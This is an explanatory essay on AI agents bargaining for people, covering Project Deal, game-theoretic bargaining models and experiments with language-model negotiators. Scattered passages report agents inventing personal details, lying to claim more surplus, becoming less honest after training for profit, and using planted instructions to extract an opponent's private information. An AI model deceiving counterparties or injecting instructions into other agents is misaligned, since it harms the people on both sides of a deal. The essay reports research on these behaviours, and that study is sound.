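Agents save the most on haggling. In the real market of Project Deal, they found possible trades among more than 500 items, then made offers and counteroffers in ordinary language with no fixed procedure. The 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The interviews took less than 11.5 hours in total, or under four minutes per deal. Few people would list, advertise and haggle over a $22 item, and Shahidi and colleagues think agents may matter most by making such small undertakings worthwhile.

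Participants seemed content. They rated the average deal close to 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for a service like this. But they were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic had not set the market up to be especially competitive. Participants' satisfaction is also weak evidence that they did well, because those represented by the weaker model got worse prices without noticing.

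Agents can negotiate for longer than people, who often settle because they have other things to do. An agent can conduct many negotiations at once and start months early, because it is limited by computing power rather than time. This helps when a good deal takes a long time to find, but it also removes some of the pressure to stop.

Using agents could also bring back part of the transaction cost in another form. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its principal buys. If so, spending might rise with the stakes. Suppose companies A and B are bargaining over a surplus of 40, and each spends 15 on extra computation to push the price in its own favour. If the two efforts cancel out, the price doesn't change and only 10 of the surplus is left. Each company would still have reason to spend the money if it expected the other to.

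### Checking performance

Some promises are easy for software to check. If A has agreed to wait, B's agent can read the cluster's log every night, with almost no effort, to see whether A's job ran at the peak hour. Promises about quality are harder to check. If A had promised only to run its job "gently", B would need to work out how much of any slowdown came from A and how much from the other 299 jobs.

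Project Deal provides little evidence about whether both sides would honor a deal, because the employees handed over their goods in person, Anthropic settled the money through gift cards, and colleagues have good reasons not to cheat each other. One incident suggests that strangers would have to watch for false statements by agents. While arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, an agent explained its slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention did no harm there, but if agents might also invent details about a used bicycle, the buyer would have to inspect it.

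Principals also have to check their own agents, which they would not need to do if they bargained themselves. Shahidi and colleagues compare agents that users bring with them to "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. Borrowed agents are convenient and work smoothly with the platform, but they may steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell. If the cluster's operator supplied both A and B, it could make them favour deals that earned it a commission. Shahidi and colleagues expect principals to rely on published tests of agents' performance and to worry, with reason, that developers will tune agents to the tests.

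An agent must also decide how far to trust the agent it is bargaining with. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic wants its agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid, and that it has explored having users sign a document setting out an agent's task and rules. Such a document could settle some disputes about what an agent had authority to promise, but someone still has to write it, and it can only include the wishes that the principal thought to mention.

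### The cost that binds

With agents, the transaction costs for the cluster might fall to 1 for finding the job, 1 for haggling and 1 for reading the log. Working out what the hour is worth could still cost the two companies 10, since only their staff know about deadlines and unhappy customers. The total of 13 is well below the surplus of 40, so the deal goes through, and most of the cost is now in learning what the principals want.

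The experiments support this, with one qualification. In Project Swap, people's tastes were complicated, and the agents' main handicap was not knowing them. Bansal and colleagues removed that problem by giving their simulated customers short, complete lists of requirements, and the agents were instead weak at searching and comparing offers. Where a principal's wishes are easy to state, as when B wants only fast responses, search may remain the bigger obstacle. For most of what people buy, and for companies whose priorities change from day to day, the harder part is telling the agent what they want.

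Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reaches a similar view from the history of trading rules. Aldridge argues that each new technology moved the main constraint on market design, from the rationality of traders to speed, then to control over the order of transactions, and now to how many dimensions of their preferences participants can report.

This constraint may also ease. The 61% match came from a five-minute chat, and an agent that had worked for someone for years would know much more. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that notices a house-hunter likes large windows and nearby parks before the house-hunter has said so. But an agent that knows its principal this well could also reveal more. 凤凰网 reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and that one agent used planted instructions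 to try to make its opponent reveal private information. If B's agent knows that the quiet hour is worth exactly 100, A's agent has a reason to try the same tactic.

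## How two agents divide the gain from a deal

Suppose A holds the right to the peak hour and the two agents have no secrets from each other, so they know that any price between 60 and 100 would be acceptable to both. They still have to pick one, and a lower price saves B exactly as much as it loses A.

### Nash's solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out the conditions a reasonable settlement should meet, without modelling the haggling that leads to it. The settlement should leave no possible gain unused, and it should treat the two sides alike when their positions are alike. It should not change when one side measures its gains in different units, or when someone rules out prices the parties would not have chosen anyway. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement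 point, meaning what each side gets if they make no deal.

If A and B fail to agree, the job runs. A then has its 60, so a price of p gives it a gain of p − 60. B pays p to avoid a loss of 100, so its gain is 100 − p. Nash's rule picks the price that maximises

(p − 60)(100 − p).

A price of 65 or 95 gives a product of 5 × 35 = 175. The product peaks at 400 when p = 80, and each principal then gains 20.

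An even split of the surplus can still favour the side with the better fallback. Suppose B could rent other machines for the hour at a cost of 70. Without a deal, B would then pay only 70, so the formula becomes (p − 60)(70 − p) and the price falls by 15 to 65, even though B never uses the rental.

Fear of losing the deal also affects the price, because Nash measured gains by how much each party values them, taking into account its attitude to risk. Suppose A's company is so cautious that a gain four times as large is worth only twice as much to it. A's factor in the product becomes the square root of p − 60, and the price drops to about 73.3.

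### Taking turns

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced a bargaining model that accounts for who speaks first and how long the talks last, which Nash's rule does not. In his model, B names a price and A accepts or rejects it. If A rejects it, A names a price in the next round, and they alternate until one accepts. Each side has a discount factor, the fraction of a gain's value that survives one round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of 20 in the next round is worth 18 now.

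Suppose both factors are 0.9, and let x be the gain that the proposing agent can keep. An agent that rejects an offer can propose next and keep x itself, but a gain of x one round later is worth only 0.9x today. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and no more. The two shares add up to the surplus, so x + 0.9x = 40 and x is about 21.1. B proposes and keeps 21.1, A gets the other 18.9, and the price is about 78.9. A accepts at once, so neither agent waits, but the price depends on how much each would lose by waiting. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out.

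When the factors differ, the side that moves first gets a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. If A's factor falls to 0.5, B's share is 0.5/0.55, or about 91% of the surplus, and the price falls to 63.6.

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | Who offers first | Price B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | B | 78.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | A | 81.1 |
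| 0.5 | 0.9 | B | 63.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | B | 92.7 |

Going first is worth about 2 here, while patience can be worth 15 or more. When the two factors are equal and close to 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the price approaches Nash's 80. Data from human bargaining support at least the direction of the patience effect. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

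A fallback has a different effect in this model. If B can leave the talks at any time and rent machines for 90, the price stays at about 80, because renting would be more expensive. If the rental costs 70, B would rather rent than pay 80, so A has to lower the price to about 70. Nash's formula would have given 75 in the first case and 65 in the second. Before using the formula, a designer therefore has to decide whether the fallback is what happens while the agents are still bargaining or something B can get only by ending the talks.

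When the number of rounds is fixed, it can affect the split more than patience does. If B makes a single offer that A can only accept or reject, B offers just over 60. If A can reject that offer and make a final one, A can ask for almost 100 in the second round. That gain of 40 is worth 36 to A now, so B has to offer 96 in the first round. A cluster's operator could therefore move most of the surplus from one company to the other, perhaps unintentionally, by adding one round to the bargaining protocol.

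### What patience means for software

Delay can harm an agent's principal even though the agent itself does not get tired or hungry. A's deadline may be close, or another job may take the night slot while the agents talk. In each round, a connection may also fail or a budget may run out, and a 10% risk of losing the deal affects an agent's calculations in the same way as a discount factor of 0.9. The bargaining agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) makes a small allowance of this kind by multiplying both sides' discount factors by 0.97 when it does not know how many rounds are left.

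An agent in a hurry is still at a disadvantage when bargaining is fast. Suppose the factors of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B apply to each hour of delay. With one offer an hour, the price is 63.6. If the agents exchange offers every second, each loses almost nothing per round, but A still loses value much faster than B, so the price rises only to about 65.3. It rises because B no longer gains an advantage from going first.

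A principal can also tell its agent how patient to be. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but both agents knew both discount factors. When the buyer was more patient (a discount factor of 0.9 against the seller's 0.4), its predicted share of the surplus was about 91%, and it got 70.9%. With the factors reversed, its predicted share was about 13%, and it got 40.2%. The buyer got more when it was the more patient side, as theory predicts, but the split was closer to even than predicted, and going first hardly mattered.

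The factors that Liang and Xu varied in their main experiment together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total.

A principal may therefore gain by having its agent act more patient than the principal is. When one round of delay left the principal with 70% of its gain, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if told that it left 90%. Overstating patience helped buyers less reliably. When one round of delay actually left 90%, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if told that it left less.

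Pretending also gains less if the talks take longer. Suppose A's true factor is 0.5, but its company tells both agents that it is 0.9. If B believes this and they agree at once, the price rises from 63.6 to 78.9. But Liang and Xu's agents took about three rounds on average, when theory predicted one or two. After two extra rounds, A's gain of 18.9 would be worth 4.7 to its company, only 1.1 more than the 3.6 it could have had immediately by being honest.

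### Trading one issue against another

When agents negotiate only a price, they can only divide a fixed surplus. Adding a second issue can make the surplus larger. In the earlier example, the hospital had only 50 to spend and so could not meet A's minimum of 60. Suppose it has also reserved a fast overnight connection, which is worth 10 to the hospital and 50 to A's company. B offers A the connection and 50 in cash. A then receives 100 in value for giving up 60, and the hospital gives up 60 to avoid a loss of 100. Each side gains 40, which is also the split under Nash's rule.

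Negotiators call this logrolling. Each side concedes what it values less to get what it values more. An agent that tried to settle the peak hour before mentioning the connection would have reported that no deal was possible.

Language-model agents can reach deals that capture much of the possible joint gain, though not equally well. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested them on cases from a business school's negotiation course, in which each side had to work out what the other wanted. In one case, a job offer with several terms, pairs of students captured an average of 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain. Two GPT-5 agents captured 96.0%, two Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80.0%, and two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75.4%.

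Zhu and colleagues then added software that made each agent keep notes on the other side's preferences and plan every round. Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3%, GPT-5 barely changed, and no model remained significantly worse than the students. The weaker results therefore seem to have come partly from poor record-keeping, which a company can fix without buying a better model.

### Stronger models

The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku in Project Deal's two mixed markets, where some employees had Opus agents and others had Haiku agents. When Opus sold an item in one of these markets and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Using the sales in all four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went to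 the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of the price gap may come from Opus finding better trading partners, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

The employees didn't notice the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

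*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, though in that study the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Liang and Xu found the same advantage for larger models among OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 gave up 35.2% of the surplus when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, but took 52.3% when buying from it. GPT-5.2 did better partly because it held out longer as a seller, which is broadly consistent with Rubinstein's model.

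A model's strength predicted the split less well across developers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the strongest models in the experiment, but it kept only 27.3% of the surplus when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google. A company that picks its agent by general ability may get one that bargains poorly as a seller.

GPT-5 did well against people when they negotiated only over price. Zhu and colleagues had it buy a property from business students, and it took 60.3% of the surplus. The students were always the sellers, so their role may explain part of the gap. The students also negotiated a hiring case with seven terms, after a lesson on this kind of negotiation. They got 53.8%, which was not significantly more than half.

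Agents can also reach a good total while habitually giving too much away. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the colours were worth to them, but not what they were worth to the others. The researchers then replayed the same games with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that work out the other players' likely values from the trades those players accept or refuse, then propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

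The Bayesian agents gained the most, 74% of the possible total in the simplest version, although other players often refused their offers. GPT-4o agents gained about as much as people but traded differently. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, while the language models proposed trades that gained them little, sometimes giving five chips for one, and the other players usually accepted. Qian, Zhu and colleagues report the same contrast in the version they published in 2026, which includes several newer models. Each kind of player faced only its own kind, so nobody exploited this generosity. B's agent might exploit it if A's agent behaved like GPT-4o and took the first price above 60.

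### Instructions against model strength

For the competition of more than 180,000 negotiations mentioned earlier, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan of the MIT Sloan School of Management and their colleagues invited people from over 40 countries to write prompts for bargaining agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. They bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job.

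An agent named The Art of the Deal, instructed to care only about winning, struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much as possible. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. Curhan concludes that software does not tolerate endless rudeness, although people tend to assume it does.

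The evidence for warmth is correlational. Entrants wrote their own prompts, and those who thought of being friendly may have written better instructions in other ways. The overall ranking also rewarded leaving the other side with a good impression, which favours friendly agents. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents could get strong terms when they did reach a deal. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with rudeness. Under Nash's rule, that side would also get a bad price, however polite the other agent was.

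In Project Deal, by contrast, results depended on the model and hardly at all on the instructions. Employees who asked for tough bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. After accounting for that, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices, buying prices or the chance of a sale. There were only 69 participants, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Anthropic also cites a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

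These results are consistent if we separate tone from incentives. Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" changes how it talks but doesn't specify which offers to refuse, whereas a discount factor or a minimum price does. In Liang and Xu's trials with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, patience moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points and the choice of model by about 17. So instructions can matter more than model strength when they change what an agent should accept, and less when they only change its tone. However, Liang and Xu's agents took each other's stated patience as fact. In practice, B might not believe that A was in no hurry.

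### Efficient splits that people may still reject

A waits whether B pays 61, 80 or 99, so all three outcomes are equally efficient. But if a weaker agent accepts 65 instead of 80, A's company loses 15 a night, or 5,475 over a year of nightly deals, and B's company gains the same amount.

One reason to object is that, outside an experiment, the party with less money will often be at a disadvantage. That party will often be less able to wait, which reduces its share in Rubinstein's model, and will often have a weaker agent, as did the people who got worse prices in Project Deal. Worse deals then leave it less to spend on a better agent. Anthropic raises the possibility that such gaps compound existing inequality, which is one argument for providing capable agents publicly.

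Agents may also get a larger share by lying. Zhu and colleagues found that agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take more of the surplus, and that lying was often more common when only price was at stake. The model o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in negotiations over several issues and 46.8% in price haggling. If the deal still goes through, the lie changes how the money is divided but not the total, so its effect won't show up in a measure of efficiency.

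An unequal offer sometimes destroys the gain, because people often turn down a lopsided split even when refusing costs them money. The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* therefore offers people at least 37% of the amount at stake, but will offer other agents as little as 26%. For the cluster, those minimums would mean a price of at least 74.8 if a person bargained for A's company and at least 70.4 if software did. A's company might get a better price by sending an employee, or an agent known to refuse poor offers.

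A's company would first have to realise that it was getting a poor price. Anthropic could see Haiku's disadvantage because it had run the same market several times with different models. A's company would see only that B had paid 65 for an hour worth 60. It couldn't tell that this was a small share of the gain without also knowing that B would have paid up to 100.

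## Why deals fail when each side hides its values

B has good reason to hide that the quiet hour is worth 100 to it, because an A that knew this could hold out for 99. For the same reason, A won't reveal that it would accept 60 to wait. B understates what the hour is worth and A overstates the least it would accept, so they sometimes miss a deal that would have suited both. This can happen even if the agents can exchange as many messages as they like and neither makes a mistake.

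Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, uses the example of a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's apple trees to show why hidden values can block a worthwhile deal. The apple-grower would pay her to keep one more bee, but he doesn't know what it would cost her. If he offered all that the bee is worth to him, she would accept whenever her cost was lower, but he would gain nothing. So he offers less, and if her cost falls between his offer and the bee's worth to him, they lose a worthwhile deal. The same can happen if she names the fee, because she will ask for more than her cost.

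Suppose B knows only that A's minimum is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely, and makes one final offer of p. A accepts with probability p/100, and B then gains 100 − p. B's expected gain is therefore

p(100 − p)/100,

which is largest at p = 50. A's minimum is 60, so A refuses and the job runs. An offer of 61 would have worked this time, but it would have earned B less on average across all the minimums A might have had.

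Talking first does not solve the problem. A could announce that its minimum is 60, but it would make the same announcement with a minimum of 20 if that brought a better price, so B has no reason to believe it.

### The sealed-offer game

When B makes a final offer, only B can shade its price. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game in which both sides can. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. They trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and otherwise they make no deal. Suppose that A's minimum, s, and B's maximum, b, are independent and each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

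With honest offers, A would ask 60, B would bid 100, and they would trade at 80. But if A always asked honestly, B would do best to bid two-thirds of its value, about 67, and pay only 63. A has the same temptation to ask for more. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The best-known equilibrium of this game has both sides shading their offers along straight lines:

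A's ask = 25 + ⅔s

B's bid = 8⅓ + ⅔b

If A follows its formula, B can't do better than bid 75 when its value is 100. A's ask is equally likely to fall anywhere between 25 and about 92. If B raised its bid from 75 to 76, it would gain the deals in which A asks between 75 and 76, each worth about 25 to B. But it would also pay half a unit more whenever A asked between 25 and 75. That range is 50 times as wide, so the extra cost is 50 × ½ = 25, which cancels the gain.

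With these formulas, the bid reaches the ask only if b is at least 25 more than s.

| A's minimum | B's maximum | A asks | B bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 65 | 75 | deal at 70 |
| 60 | 90 | 65 | 68.3 | deal at 66.7 |
| 60 | 80 | 65 | 61.7 | no deal, 20 lost |
| 20 | 40 | 38.3 | 35 | no deal, 20 lost |

The original cluster deal still goes through, but it would fail if the slowdown cost B 80 instead of 100. Across all possible values, the agents complete only 56% of the deals that would benefit them both. The deals they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still get about 84% of the possible gain, an average of 14.1 out of 16.7 per pair of agents. A single final offer from B would have captured only 75%.

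The game also has worse equilibria. If A always asks 100 and B always bids 0, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing its price alone.

### A limit on all bargaining rules

The obvious response is to look for better rules, perhaps with more rounds, a chat channel or a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such rules can remove the problem entirely. Their theorem covers every mechanism, meaning every set of rules fixed in advance that turns the parties' messages into an outcome and payments. It applies to one buyer, one seller and one indivisible thing, such as the peak hour, under these assumptions:

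- Each side knows its own value but sees the other's as a random draw from a known range, and the two draws are independent.
- Every value within each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their average gain, and the thing is worth the same sum to them however rich they are.

No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

- **Efficient:** the trade happens whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, and only then.
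- **Incentive compatible:** each side does best by reporting its true value if the other does so too.
- **Voluntary participation:** no side that knows its own value expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out.
- **Budget balance:** the seller receives what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy.

Any limit on what incentive-compatible mechanisms can achieve also applies to haggling, even though haggling agents don't report their true values to anyone. Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to show this. Suppose a mediator knows how agents would play any given bargaining game in equilibrium. The mediator could ask each agent privately for its value, work out how the game would have ended, and impose that result. Lying to the mediator would have the same effect as playing the original game as if one had a different value. If an agent could gain by doing that, it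 would already have done so in the original game. The agents can therefore do no better than report honestly, and their honest reports lead to the same result as haggling.

The next step of the proof is to calculate how much B must gain for honest reporting to be worthwhile. Suppose the rules are efficient, and consider a B whose value is 80. It trades whenever A's minimum is below 80, which is 80% of the time. If it reported 79, it would trade on the terms meant for a B with that value and gain 1 more from each trade than such a B would. To keep it honest, the rules must therefore leave it about 0.8 better off on average than a B with a value of 79. Adding up these differences from a value of 0 shows that a B with value b must expect a gain of at least b²/200, which is 32 for a value of 80 and 50 for a value of 100.

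Averaged over all of B's possible values, this comes to 16.7. By the same reasoning, A must also expect 16.7 on average, so together they must expect 33.3 for both to be honest. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only 16.7 per pair. An outsider would have to pay the other 16.7, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also prove that, for these evenly spread values, no voluntary game without a subsidy has an equilibrium that realises more of the possible gains from trade than Chatterjee and Samuelson's straight-line equilibrium, which realises 84%. Agents that bargain faster or write more persuasively therefore cannot raise that share as long as each does the best it can for its own principal.

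But a real cluster may not fit the assumptions. If everyone knows that A's minimum is below 70 and B's value is above 80, the ranges do not overlap, and a fixed price of 75 works every time. A fixed price can also work if only a few values are possible. Suppose A's job is either routine, with a minimum of 60, or urgent, with a minimum of 140, and the slowdown costs B either 100 or 10. At a price of 80, they trade exactly when B's cost exceeds A's minimum. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example, and point out that perfect efficiency becomes impossible again once there is a small chance of every value in between. But the loss from keeping the fixed price is small if that chance is small.

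Wealth effects can also make efficient trade possible. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) assume that a party would pay more for the same thing if it were richer. Trade can then be efficient if each side's preferences do not depend too strongly on its private information. This exception probably offers little to two companies that want an hour of computing for the money it earns.

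### What is left of the Coase theorem

Farrell (1987) argues in *Information and the Coase Theorem* that the theorem is important only if efficient negotiation is likely. He doubts that it is useful to blame a failed deal on some "bargaining imperfection", although one can always do so. According to Maskin, Farrell treats bargaining with hidden values as a counterexample to the theorem and sees a role for government in it. A government could restore efficiency by imposing a scheme that leaves one side worse off than it would be with no agreement. Medema's version of the theorem avoids the objection only by assuming that information is free.

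Maskin replies to Farrell that the loss comes from monopoly power combined with hidden information, not from externalities. The apple-grower would shade his offer in the same way if pollination were an ordinary service that he bought from a single supplier. Maskin argues that the loss fades when there are many traders on each side. Satterthwaite and Williams, in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, prove this for one kind of auction, where the gap between a trader's bid and its true value shrinks at least as fast as the number of traders grows. This doesn't help A and B, because only A can sell B relief from A's job.

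Maskin also notes that an offer made with hidden information is efficient in a weaker sense. If each side knows only its own value, the two can't both be sure that any other contract would make them both better off. An observer would need to know both values to see the loss.

Hidden values also make the initial right matter more. In the straight-line equilibrium, the right changes hands only if the other side values it at least 25 more than the holder does. Suppose the hour is worth 60 to A and avoiding the slowdown is worth 80 to B. If A holds the right, A keeps it and runs the job, which leaves the two agents jointly worse off by 20. If B holds the right, B keeps it and A waits. So both the efficiency claim and the invariance claim fail, even though neither agent has paid anything to negotiate.

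### How language models bargain with hidden values

The largest of these experiments is a tournament by the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, described in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models, all released in 2025, negotiated over the prices of 600 products. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then exchanged messages and binding offers for up to ten rounds. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the products. For the other 200, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so the agents should have walked away.

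The table covers only the 400 products on which both sides could gain. Each figure is an average over all five opponents, and the shares are based only on completed deals.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
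| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | about 94% | about 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 made the toughest opening offers of the five models, averaging 3.04 times its own minimum, while the others started at about twice theirs. It still closed the most deals, probably because it also conceded the fastest, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round. If A bargained like that with a minimum of 60, its offers would be roughly 182, 115, 85 and 71. If B's maximum were 120, it could accept the second offer, and if its maximum were 100, it could accept the third. Starting high lets the seller find out how much each buyer will pay, and conceding quickly keeps it from losing the deal while it does so.

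Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded most slowly as a seller, got a large share of the surplus but closed the fewest deals in that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share, yet it also made the fewest deals. These are correlations across only five models, and o3's lead over GPT-4.1 in deals closed as a seller is tiny. A safer conclusion is that o3's high opening prices didn't reduce the number of deals it closed, though they might against a buyer that had learned to wait for the price of 71.

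When a good deal was possible, each model accepted a price beyond its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. This happened more often with the other 200 products, where no good deal was possible. GPT-4.1 sold those products below its minimum in 2.3% of negotiations overall and in 11.5% when the buyer was o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5% of its negotiations with o3. A company can prevent this with a few lines of ordinary code that block any offer or acceptance beyond the limit.

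Deal rates of 86% to 98% do not refute the theory, even though they are far higher than the 56% in the sealed-offer game, because most of these deals were easy. For a product that had sold for between $100 and $200, the seller's minimum was between $60 and $90, and the buyer's maximum was between $40 and $210. A fixed price of $90 would have closed about 89% of the worthwhile deals in that example and realised about 98% of the possible gain. The hidden values therefore mattered little for such a product, although whoever set that price would have needed to know the ranges.

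*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested newer models on a version of the sealed-offer game with up to six rounds and an exchange of messages. The range of buyer values was entirely above the range of seller values, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. The agents closed at least 97.5% of deals in every condition. When only one side knew both values, the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the surplus with all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although theory suggests that the informed side should get most of it.

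The informed agents tried to mislead. Another model rated their honesty at just over 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. They gained little from it because they made modest opening offers and conceded more. The uninformed agents, who didn't know the other side's limit, opened beyond it in about two-thirds of the trials and moved the price in their favor.

Current agents may therefore complete more deals than the theory predicts partly because they are bad at exploiting their secrets. Training could change that. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from bargaining, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, their combined gain fell below that of the untrained agents. Companies will want agents that get better prices, and it can be rational for each company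 to train its own agent this way even though they all lose some deals as a result.

Hidden information can also delay a deal. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. A buyer with high demand would like to pretend it is low in order to pay less. In theory, when the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer. The seller learns from the refusal that demand is low, but the negotiation takes an extra round.

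The agents agreed in 98.9% of these negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus before delay costs. But they took longer to agree than theory predicts, and after the stated delay costs they kept only 66.2% of the surplus, against 96.4% in theory. Liang and Xu call this calculation a stress test, because a round between software agents lasts seconds and may cost a real company almost nothing. The strongest group of models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, and realised 98.9% of the surplus before delay costs. The weakest group realised 91.0%, and in 19.2% of its negotiations one side accepted a contract that lost it money, which never happened in the strongest group.

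These results don't test the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem because it applies only when both sides have hidden values, and the seller here had none.

### Proving a value

The theorem assumes that nobody can check a reported value. Software might change that, since an agent can show its code or attach a cryptographic proof to a claim. But an agent that can prove its exact value may not want to. If B proves that the quiet hour is worth 100 and A then makes a final offer, A will ask for 100 and B will gain nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which a party that reveals everything gets no more than it would by walking away.

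More deals can succeed if an agent can prove that its value lies within a range. Suppose everyone knows that A's minimum is 60 and that B's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, and A makes one final offer. A does best to ask for 80, so half of the worthwhile deals fail. Now suppose B can prove that its value is below 80 whenever that is true. A asks for 70 if B provides this proof and 80 if it doesn't, and three-quarters of the deals succeed. A earns more on average, B gains 5 if its value is 75, and B is never worse off. If B can also prove when its value is below 70, even more deals succeed.

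In earlier models of provable claims, the parties usually ended up revealing everything, because others took silence as a bad sign. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) finds that other outcomes are possible when consumers choose what to prove to a seller. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) shows that two parties who both have secrets can take turns exchanging provable hints. They either reach an efficient outcome after a limited number of rounds, or the outcome keeps improving the longer they talk.

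DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider agents that can read each other's programs. Each program reveals its true value only if the other program will do the same and then keep to an agreed rule, such as trading at the midpoint whenever a deal is possible. If the other program is different, the first reveals nothing and refuses to trade as punishment. Neither side gains by switching to another program, so efficient trade is an equilibrium. The impossibility theorem does not apply here because a program that can prove its value no longer needs to be paid for honesty.

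The condition on disclosure matters because evidence often reveals more than the fact it is meant to prove. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn the army's weak point. If the country cannot first ensure that the other side won't attack that point, it keeps the inspectors out, and a war can follow. Similarly, B might prove its losses with customer records, but those records would also show A's company when B is most desperate.

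The result has limits even in theory. It shows that efficient outcomes are possible, but many other outcomes are also equilibria, and the agents would still have to settle on one way to divide the gain. In the basic version, each program cooperates with only one specific partner program and would reject any other, even one that behaved identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton offer a more flexible design, but say that current systems cannot achieve the required transparency. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical and that agents' commitments may be incompatible.

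When agents act for companies, transparent code helps only if someone can also verify where an agent's minimum came from. A's code may prove that A will report the minimum its company gave it, but if the company writes 75 in the instructions instead of 60, even a perfectly transparent agent will pass on the lie. Choosing the instructions then becomes a move in the bargaining game, and the theorem applies to that game too.

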